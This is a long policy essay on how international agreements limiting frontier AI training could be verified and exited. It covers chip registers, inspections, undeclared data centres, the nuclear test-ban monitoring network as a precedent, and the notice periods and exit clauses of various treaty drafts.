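Under Article V of the draft, each party must register every cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s. The register lists the chips' location, type, number and serial numbers, and how they are connected. Parties must update it at least every 90 days and get the technical body's approval before moving any chips. A broken chip counts as working until inspectors have seen it destroyed.

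Somebody then has to check that the register is accurate, which is fairly simple for declared sites. Inspectors can count the chips and install cameras to check that nobody removes them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought governments could start doing this immediately.

Sales records are often the best evidence of undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is only 5 percent of the total, but it would be enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000 chips each.

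New chips are easier to track than existing ones. Under Article VI, inspectors would track each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and any factory where they could not do this would have to stop production. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work today because only a few companies make the most advanced chips, their memory and the machines used to produce them.

Software might also confirm roughly where a chip is by timing its replies to servers in known places, since no signal travels faster than light. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, judges that this needs engineering work but no fundamental research. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, include location checks among the methods the United States could introduce in about a year to enforce its export controls. They think the same methods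 could help monitor an international agreement, though a government determined to defeat the checks is harder to guard against than a dishonest customer.

Scher and colleagues would bring the largest clusters under monitoring first. The days in this table run from the agreement's entry into force:

| Cluster size, in H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Target for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Day 1 |
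| 10,000 | About 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The timetable suits the smaller clusters, because inspectors would arrive at about the time a run begun on the first day could pass the ceiling. It works for the largest clusters only if governments already know where those clusters are. The timetable also conflicts with Article V, which gives parties 120 days to locate and consolidate every cluster above the limit. A party that followed the timetable could still miss that deadline for its smallest clusters.

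### Inside a declared data centre

Inspectors who know where the chips are would still need to find out what the chips are doing. Most would be running existing models for customers, which the draft allows. Article VII lists several ways to distinguish this from prohibited training: on-site inspectors; tamper-proof cameras; measurements of power, heat and network traffic; devices built into the chips; and reruns of declared work.

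In a rerun, the operator first records the code and data behind each piece of work and gives inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of each record. The fingerprint is a short string that reveals nothing about the contents but would no longer match if someone altered the record later. Inspectors then choose a sample of the records, repeat that work in a data centre that both sides have built and guard together, and compare the results. Finally, they add up the hours to check that any time the operator cannot account for is too short for a prohibited run.

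Inspectors have little margin for error at a large site. In ninety days, 10,000 H100s could complete about 77 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, so inspectors would have to account for nearly 99 percent of the chips' time to rule out even one such run. With 1,000 chips, they would have to account for about 87 percent.

Researchers have sketched most of the equipment for this kind of checking, but much of it does not exist yet. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are the most hopeful about devices that sit outside the chip, for example on network cables. Older factories can make these devices, so rival governments could produce or inspect them together. The main estimates are:

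| Method | Estimate by | When it could be ready |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspections | Scher and Thiergart, Ansari | Now |
| Devices outside the chip | Harack and colleagues | Several months of focused work, at the fastest |
| A secure processor added to existing chips | Scher and Thiergart | Less than two years to design and test, then time to install |
| Meters built into new chips | Ansari | 18 months to 4 years, then 4 more years to spread |
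| Rules on data-centre computing as a whole | Harack and colleagues | Within five years, with serious effort |

The estimate of several months is probably too optimistic for a treaty between rivals. Harack and colleagues themselves say many questions remain about the cost and difficulty of installing such devices at scale. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around both the built-in and the external devices until researchers make substantial progress. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes one external method, but the method yields only raw evidence of how a cluster was used. Inspectors would still have to compare that evidence with the operator's declaration and the rules.

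Classifying work from the outside has a similar weakness. Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Those tests took place in cooperative conditions, and nobody had systematically tested the software against an operator trying to mislead it.

Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing if they adopted them today, whereas Scher and Thiergart say that inspections could start at once. These judgements are compatible, because Harack and colleagues assume that states will want to protect their secrets. A government would need much less new technology if it were willing to show its code and data to a rival's inspectors, or if it switched off its chips while inspectors watched. Article VII requires switching off the chips whenever other methods give too little assurance.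 Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, treats this as a last resort, since the chips then earn nothing. A method that neither exposes secrets nor leaves the chips idle would take years to develop.

Military data centres are the hardest case. Article VII allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, which may be the only way to get armed forces to accept the agreement. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other parties might see this as unfair. The lighter checks would also give the least assurance about the sites that rivals worry about most.

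### Sites that nobody has declared

Koopmanschap and Barten consider undeclared data centres the weakest point of any agreement that relies on controlling chips. Satellites, supported by public records, can find most sites with 10,000 H100s or more if nobody has tried to hide them. Below that size, the chance of finding a site falls sharply. If a government is actively concealing its sites, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden ones with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They add that the 10,000 figure rests on one open study and that intelligence agencies may do better.

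Electricity data is of limited help in verification. A large, steady load shows that something is running but not what it is, and outsiders usually need the utility's cooperation to see the records. Ansari found no published study of how often such data would raise a false alarm.

Detection also gets harder as algorithms improve. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest of these rates, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 370 in three years. Governments that wait for better monitoring technology may therefore have to monitor much smaller sites by the time it is ready.

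This is the main reason Article VIII of the draft restricts research as well as training. Article IX suggests that American and Chinese officials monitor research by interviewing AI researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the leading AI companies had about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to follow a good share of them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds checks on the computing, such as whether the algorithms in use were already known, but some of its methods for checking training data need further research. Barnett warns that rules aimed at human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research.

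If satellites or informants point to a suspicious site, a party can request a challenge inspection under Article X. Once the Executive Council approves it, the host government has 24 hours to grant access. Meanwhile, other parties may watch the site and search vehicles that leave it. No country would have to accept more than twenty such inspections a year.

Under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would both have to approve every challenge inspection, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. They modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote within twelve hours to stop it. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, would let a majority of a fifteen-member council approve an inspection.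 That rule would make it easier to catch a great power violating the treaty, but harder to persuade one to join. Governments may also be reluctant to request challenge inspections at all. The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997, and no member requested one in its first twenty-five years.

The Scher draft partly makes up for the veto by giving the United States and China everything the technical body learns, so that each can reach its own conclusion. If one of them blocked an inspection of itself, the other would at least know about the refusal.

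Whistleblowers could report violations that satellites cannot detect. Article X would protect anyone who reported a violation in good faith, along with their family, and would cancel any confidentiality agreement that prevented them from reporting it. Parties would have to offer them asylum. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use, but cannot say how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Scher and colleagues note that states could also pay informants, though this might look like paying citizens to betray their country.

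### A duty that nobody may check

Inspection rights normally begin only when a treaty binds the state concerned. The interim obligation does not require a signatory to report anything, admit inspectors or answer questions. A signatory to the Scher draft that hid its chips would probably breach that obligation, but the other signatories would have no right to look for the chips.

This gap could last for years. If an AI agreement took as long to enter into force as the Rome Statute did, the first complete chip registers would be due about four years after negotiators finished the text. Some states would also ratify late, and until they did, they would have no duty to admit inspectors, even though the parties would already be opening their own data centres to inspection.

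Before the treaty enters into force, other governments could reliably detect only public breaches, such as the release of a model's weights. They would have to look for secret training runs and hidden chips with satellites and spies, which do not require the other state's consent. In the draft, parties promise not to interfere with such surveillance, but a state that has only signed has not yet made that promise.

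Scher and colleagues foresee part of the problem and advise states to gather intelligence and exchange information voluntarily before the agreement takes effect, so that each has a rough idea of what the others own. This is sensible, but it helps least with a government that plans to cheat, because that government can decline to volunteer anything.

Negotiators could do better by having signatories apply the inspection articles provisionally before the treaty binds them, as Iran did with its wider inspection protocol under the nuclear deal, or by arranging trial inspections separately. The United States and the Soviet Union held such trials for the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which they had not ratified fourteen years after signing it, largely because the Americans doubted they could verify it. In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured the force of an American nuclear explosion in Nevada,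 and the next month American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. The two governments then agreed on new verification rules and ratified the treaty.

### The test-ban treaty's monitoring network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, the subject of the American dispute over signature in 1999, has gone furthest in closing this gap. It has never entered into force, but its monitoring network has operated for decades. In November 1996, two months after the treaty opened for signature, the signatories set up a Preparatory Commission to build the network so that it would be ready when the treaty took effect. The Commission's staff in Vienna run it provisionally.

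The plan is for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries, and about 300 of these 337 facilities are working. Of the stations, 170 measure vibrations in the ground, 60 detect very low-frequency sound in the air, 11 detect sound in the oceans, and 80 sample the air for radioactive particles or gases. The signatories pay about $130 million a year for the whole organisation. The United States contributes more than a fifth of that, although it has not ratified the treaty.

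The network detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017. More than twenty stations recorded the first, although its yield was less than a kiloton and the network was only partly built. Two weeks later, a station in northern Canada picked up traces of radioactive xenon that matched the explosion. North Korea has never signed the treaty, so the network can detect tests even by a state that has accepted no duty under it.

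The stations cannot settle every dispute over whether a country has carried out a test. In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably carrying out very small tests that broke the ban, which Russia denied. The treaty allows on-site inspections in such cases if 30 of the 51 members of its executive council agree, but only once it is in force, so nobody could request one. Inspectors have meanwhile practised on mock sites, most ambitiously in Jordan in 2014.

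Until the treaty takes effect, countries can also switch off their stations. In August 2019, days after a deadly explosion at a Russian missile range, several Russian stations that measure radioactivity stopped sending data. A Russian deputy foreign minister said, when asked about this, that sharing the data was voluntary.

In November 2023 Putin signed a law revoking Russia's 2000 ratification of the treaty. Officials said they wanted to match the position of the United States, which had signed but not ratified. Russia did not withdraw its signature and said it would continue to operate its 32 facilities in the network, so the revocation had little effect on monitoring. It did make Russia one of the nine states whose ratification the treaty still needs.

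Russia presumably still has an interim obligation, because it has not said it will never join. Russia may even have weakened its legal position, since only a state that has ratified can argue that long delay has ended its duty. The network's stations record an explosion regardless of the legal status of the state that caused it.

### What would work for AI

Signatories to an AI agreement could follow the Preparatory Commission's example and, before any state had ratified, fund a technical staff, agree on a format for chip registers, train inspectors, and test equipment in a few volunteer data centres. The best place to start would probably be the chip factories, because there are few of them and inspectors would not have to find chips later if they had tracked them since manufacture. This would require the cooperation of Taiwan and South Korea, where most advanced chips and memory are made.

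Detecting AI training from abroad would be much harder than detecting a nuclear test. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground in other countries, so a station in Canada can help detect a test in North Korea. A training run sends out no comparable signal. A satellite may show a large data centre, but the building can look much the same whether its chips are being used to train a new model or to run an existing one for customers. To tell the difference, inspectors need people or instruments inside, which requires the host's permission.

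Instruments in a data centre are more intrusive than a seismometer, which mostly records earthquakes and reveals few secrets. Measurements of a cluster's work might expose a company's methods or a military project. Governments shared seismic data for decades without a treaty in force, but they would probably want firmer guarantees before sharing data from a cluster.

There was also time to build the test-ban network, which was still incomplete after more than twenty-five years. The standard it had to meet stayed the same, because a one-kiloton explosion is as easy to detect now as it was in 1996, whereas a compute threshold has to fall as algorithms improve. North Korea's tests did not make the network pointless, because its main task is to detect explosions and it detected them. Under an agreement to prevent superintelligence, detecting a successful run afterwards might be too late.

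A preparatory arrangement would rest on consent, so a signatory could ask the inspectors to leave without breaking any legal duty. Their departure would be public, as is a government's refusal to surrender a suspect to the International Criminal Court. The other signatories would know that they could no longer check whether a prohibited run had started, and could respond by delaying their own ratifications or watching the country more closely.

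## Could an agreement on training runs rest on endorsement and free exit?

Governments have kept most of the test-ban monitoring network running for decades without a treaty in force. Perhaps they could similarly keep to a limit on training runs that isn't legally binding.

Suppose a group of governments publicly endorses a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP on any training run. Each says it will keep its own agencies and companies below it. The text is a political commitment, so a government that changes its mind can withdraw the same day by publishing a notice.

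No government has proposed an agreement of exactly this kind, but the idea is plausible. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two countries to discuss the pace of AI development in their September dialogue. If they ever agree on a pace, they will probably put it in a fact sheet before a treaty.

The argument for such an arrangement has three premises: more governments will join if they can leave easily; governments that have kept to the ceiling for a while will trust one another more; and if one leaves, its public notice will warn the others in time. Each premise has some truth, but the third depends on how fast a government can train a model once it has left.

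### Whether easy exit brings in more states

In *Exiting Treaties*, Helfer compares an exit clause to insurance. A government that is unsure how an agreement will turn out risks less by joining if it can leave, so more governments should join. But the clause also makes each member's promise less credible, because the others know that member may leave once the promise becomes hard to keep.

Existing AI agreements seem to show that governments endorse more readily than they ratify. More than eighty governments endorsed the New Delhi declaration, while only the EU has ratified the Council of Europe's convention. But the declaration contains no limits, so governments may have endorsed it simply because it did not constrain them. Britain and the United States declined to endorse the Paris statement of 2025, even though they could have abandoned it at any time.

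Easy exit can also deter a state from joining. Before returning to the nuclear deal, Iran wanted a guarantee that the United States would not leave again under its next president. A government that has to give something up at the start worries more about the other side's exit than its own. Under a training ceiling, this would apply to both the United States and China, since each would give up large training runs immediately and get only the other's continued restraint in return.

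The number of members is a poor measure of success, because a government with few chips gives up nothing by endorsing the ceiling. The agreement needs the few states that could exceed the ceiling, and some American commentators oppose any limit. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, stress how much AI could add to a state's power. An article in Lawfare warns that American dominance in AI is not assured and expresses caution about any agreement that could limit it. Free exit partly answers these critics, because the United States could drop the limit at once, but it would not make up for any ground the country lost while keeping to the ceiling.

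### Whether keeping to a limit builds trust

Governments have tried a very similar arrangement. In November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a ban. No treaty required them to stop. At the end of 1959 President Dwight Eisenhower let the formal American pledge lapse and promised only to announce any new tests in advance, but all three countries kept observing the moratorium.

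At the end of August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb on 1 September. By early November it had carried out dozens more tests, including the most powerful explosion ever set off. A series on that scale takes months to prepare, so the Soviets must have begun preparing during the moratorium. The United States carried out an underground test two weeks after the first Soviet test but did not test in the atmosphere again until 25 April 1962, partly because President John F. Kennedy hesitated. In March 1962 he told Americans that they had learned from the experience "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium".

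Almost three years of restraint had not produced lasting trust and may have left the more trusting side worse prepared. The same could happen with AI. A government that believed the ceiling would last might stop building large clusters and let its training teams break up, and would then need longer to respond if a rival left the agreement.

A later moratorium did much better. The United States, Russia and China announced no nuclear tests for more than 25 years after 1996, even though the test-ban treaty was never in force. All three already had well-tested weapons, so another test would have gained them little, and the monitoring network would probably have detected it. A training run far above the ceiling could gain a government much more, and other governments would be less likely to detect it.

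Martin and Kelly (2026) are more hopeful. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, they argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. The sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, which the legal website Just Security published on 18 November, argues that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits.

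If mutual restraint is the best outcome for each government, free exit might do little harm. But much depends on what a government would do if it were certain its rival was holding back. Game theorists distinguish two situations, which the made-up scores below illustrate. Higher scores are better for the government concerned.

| | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It alone holds back |
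|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the stag hunt, a government races only because it fears that the other will. If it thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. With these scores it should hold back whenever *p* is above one half, so audits that raise its confidence could be enough to keep it in the agreement. In the prisoner's dilemma, holding back is worth 2*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + 1, so racing is better however confident the government is that the other will hold back. Both governments would be better off if neither raced, but free exit does nothing to stop them from racing.

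A government that expects superintelligence to kill everyone, whoever builds it, is in something like a stag hunt. A government that expects the winner to dominate the world is in a prisoner's dilemma. MIRI published the Scher draft, and its *Summary* (2026) of the draft acknowledges that AI has real benefits and that states do not want to fall behind their rivals. Most governments probably hold a view between these two, and an election could change it. Audits would help more in the stag hunt than in the prisoner's dilemma. They show what a government is doing now, but under free exit it can send the auditors home on the day it leaves.

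### How far ahead a leaver could get

Suppose a government leaves the agreement and starts a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the ceiling, on 100,000 chips. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second, the cluster does 4 × 10¹⁹ a second, and the run takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

That cluster is no longer especially large, since developers now build data centres that draw about a gigawatt of power. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so a gigawatt would supply about 700,000 of them, enough to finish the same run in about four days. Newer chips do more work for the same power, so the run would probably take even less time.

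| Chips, at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second each | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP | Time for 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 35,000 | 83 days | 2.3 years |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 700,000 | 4 days | 41 days |

How much a government gains by leaving also depends on how soon its rivals can start. If rivals need *r* days to resume large-scale training after they learn of the exit, and the leaver must give *n* days' notice, the leaver's head start is *r* − *n* days, or zero if that is negative. With *r* = 60, a government that leaves without notice gets a 60-day head start. Thirty days' notice halves it and ninety days' notice removes it, provided the government keeps to the ceiling during the notice period.

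This is only an illustration, and *r* is the hardest part to estimate. Rivals that had kept their chips running existing models might switch to training within weeks. Rivals without large clusters would have to build them. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a paper on how such agreements should end, the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt site would take twelve. In 1961 the United States needed two weeks to resume underground nuclear tests but almost eight months to resume atmospheric ones.

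A head start of a given length also becomes more valuable as clusters grow. In 60 days, the cluster of 100,000 chips could finish two runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, while the gigawatt site could finish fourteen, or a single run of about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

The formula assumes that the leaver is ready to start as soon as the notice ends, which is plausible because a ceiling on training would not stop it from buying chips, collecting data and testing its code on small runs. The formula measures who starts first but ignores how long each run takes. If the owner of the gigawatt site and a rival with 100,000 chips started on the same day, the rival would finish its run of 10²⁶ FLOP about 25 days later. The formula also leaves out secret training, better algorithms and the months a developer may spend turning a trained model into something useful.

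The most important problem a notice period leaves unsolved is the danger of training above the ceiling. A long enough notice period removes one reason to leave, because the leaver gains no advantage over other governments. It also gives diplomats time to change the government's mind, as happened with South Africa and The Gambia under the Rome Statute. But if they fail, the ceiling is gone, and every government may start training above it at once.

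An endorsement could include a promise to give ninety days' notice before leaving, but in practice whoever left would decide how much notice to give, as the Soviet Union did when it gave a day or two.

A state can break a treaty too. Finke assumes that the great powers would face little material pressure to comply with an AI agreement and that violating it would mainly damage their reputations. If so, a legal duty would do less to restrain them than lawyers might hope. But it would make training during the notice period a clear breach, and inspectors would keep their right to be in the data centres until that period ended.

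### Making exit slower

Swaine's remedy for the exit gap is a delay before a signatory is released from the interim obligation. The delay would achieve little by itself, because that obligation probably permits a large training run if the state keeps the model and can shut it down. A signatory could therefore send its notice and start training the same day.

Provisional application would work better, because signatories would have to keep to the ceiling itself. Negotiators would still need to include a notice period, such as the Energy Charter Treaty's sixty days, which would be just enough if *r* were 60. *Exiting the Energy Charter Treaty under the law of treaties* (Morgandi and Bartels, 2023) examines that treaty's exit rules. The American government might not have the power to hold companies to the ceiling until Congress passed a law, so provisional application by the United States could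 have little effect.

Arms control treaties often allow a party to leave only because of extraordinary events. Under Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, those events must relate to the treaty's subject and have jeopardised the country's "supreme interests" (quoted in Joyner 2012). The party must give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice and describe the events in that notice. Finke incorrectly gives the notice period as six months.

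The withdrawing party decides for itself whether events are extraordinary enough, and the reasons it must give don't have to be convincing. George W. Bush cited the threat of missiles from terrorists and rogue states when he took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on six months' notice. Under an AI agreement, almost any government could find an event to cite, such as a rival's new data centre or a surprisingly capable small model.

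North Korea showed that a notice requirement can offer little protection. In March 1993 it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003, ten days after expelling inspectors, it revived the old notice and argued that only one more day had to pass. Many governments do not recognise the withdrawal, but North Korea still tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. An AI agreement could at least close this loophole by requiring a government that takes back its notice to serve the full period if it gives notice again.

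A fixed term with no right to leave early would release everyone on the same day, so nobody would get a head start by leaving lawfully. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 came close to this. It had to run until at least the last day of 1936, and any power could end it for all of them with two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty lapsed on the earliest possible date. The other powers were then free to build warships too, but the notice rule had let one dissatisfied member end the treaty for everyone.

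Fixed terms have their own weaknesses. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, ran for ten years and was extended once for five. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, three years before the treaty expired. As Finke points out, AI developers who know the end date could also spend the final months getting chips and data ready for a burst of training, and lobbyists could organise around that date.

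### Five years, with an emergency exit

Finke imagines a five-year agreement between China and the members of NATO that would cap the computation used in training. During the five years, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. While the agreement was in force, a party could leave because of extraordinary events on four months' notice.

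The model is the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, whose members agreed to study the problem before they agreed on cuts. Finke reverses part of that order because AI moves too fast for governments to wait. The limits would come first, and the parties would later work out when it was safe to relax them.

Finke judges possible exit conditions mainly by how accurately they track whether AI has become safe to develop. The fixed term and the extraordinary-events clause both score poorly, but Finke recommends them because nobody can yet specify a good test of safety. That seems reasonable as long as the new organisation writes such a test within five years.

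The weak point is the end of the term, when a government that wanted to resume training would only have to reject the proposed conditions and refuse an extension. In effect, every party would have a free exit after five years. Keeping the cap in place until the parties agreed to lift it would solve this but make governments more reluctant to join.

Finke chose a notice period of four months so that members could respond to a state that never joined. Suppose such a state has bought enough chips to match the leading members and begins to build a data centre to house the chips. A member that gives notice at that point should be free to train by the time the data centre is finished, and the fastest one so far took about four months to build. Finke cites a study of 86 international agreements in which about 70 percent of the notice periods were longer than four months.

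A notice period can therefore be too long as well as too short. If the outsider needs *b* days to build, the notice should last at least *r* days, to protect the members who stay, and at most *b* days, to protect the member who leaves. With *r* = 60 and *b* = 120, a notice period of two to four months would work. If the members have dismantled their clusters and need longer than the outsider, no notice period can protect both. It would then be better to let the members raise the cap together at short notice, since none of them would gain on the others.

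Without such a clause, a member might rely on the general law of treaties. Finke suggests that an outsider close to overtaking the members could be a fundamental change of circumstances, which is sometimes a ground for leaving under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The argument would probably fail, because Article 62 covers only changes the parties did not foresee, and negotiators who have debated what to do about outsiders have foreseen them.

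If no outsider could realistically catch up, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw. He cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and the disputed exits from the nuclear and missile treaties. But a government that badly wants to leave may not stay just because the treaty has no withdrawal clause. It may cheat or suspend its participation, and the others might then get no notice.

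### Article XV of the Scher draft

Scher and colleagues would make leaving much harder. Under Article XV of their draft, the agreement would last indefinitely, and a party could withdraw only because of extraordinary events. During the twelve-month notice period, the party would give up its chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and officials would certify that it could no longer train or deploy dangerous AI. After it left, other states could still use force against it under Article XII.

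A party could therefore leave, but it could not lawfully keep the equipment that would make leaving worthwhile. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions go beyond what they found in earlier treaties. To support the idea that a state can still face penalties after leaving, they cite the UN sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 test.

They want these barriers because they fear that if one country left to race for superintelligence, others might follow. Exits do not always spread. The United States has left the Paris climate agreement twice, and according to Finke no other party has used its exit clause. But leaving Paris did not enable the United States to overtake everyone else within weeks. A better comparison is the American exit from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, after which Russia promptly abandoned START II.

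The table compares the notice periods. The head starts assume that the leaver keeps to the limit until its notice runs out.

| Exit rule | Notice | Head start if rivals need 60 days | Head start if rivals need a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement with free exit | None | 60 days | 365 days |
| Energy Charter Treaty, provisional application | 60 days | None | 305 days |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | None | About 275 days |
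| Finke's proposal | 4 months | None | About 245 days |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months | None | About 185 days |
| Scher draft | 12 months | None | None |

If rivals can resume training in two months, all of the binding rules give them enough time. If they need a year, only the rule in the Scher draft does. Finke estimates that the American lead over China is around seven months, so a head start of 245 days could reverse it.

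Article XV's severity is also its main political weakness. Before leaving, the United States would have to let a council that includes China oversee the removal of American chips. It is hard to imagine 67 senators agreeing to that, or China's leaders accepting the same terms for Chinese chips. A government desperate enough to leave would probably keep its chips and break the agreement.

Finke's outsider is a problem here too. If it built its data centre in four months, a member that gave notice when construction began would still be bound for eight months after the centre was finished. Scher and colleagues would reply that the members should stop the outsider with sanctions or force rather than race it. This fits their view of the danger, but it assumes that the outsider is weak enough to be stopped.

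Some people who would prefer to slow AI development under supervision also doubt that a halt could last for decades without a major power pulling out. Article XV does not say when the halt should end. Finke quotes conditions that Scher and colleagues suggest elsewhere, including an expert consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work and strong controls on misuse. But under the draft's amendment rules, the United States and China could change the agreement whenever both wanted to, as long as they remained the only members of its Executive Council. In practice, the halt would last until one of them left or both agreed to end it.

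### A short standstill

Endorsement with free exit is too weak to support a ceiling lasting years, but it could support a short standstill while governments negotiate something firmer. They could set the ceiling just above the largest run completed so far, so that nobody had to shut down a model or give up any chips. Each would promise to give thirty days' notice before withdrawing and to report its largest clusters to the others. If one broke its promise, its rivals would still have their chips and staff and could resume within weeks.

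The disadvantage is that everyone would stay ready to race. The standstill would be safest at first, when *r* is small, and would become more fragile as companies moved their staff to other work and built larger clusters. It should expire after perhaps six months unless the governments renew it. They should not ask anyone to dismantle chips until a binding agreement, with inspectors and a notice period, has replaced the standstill.
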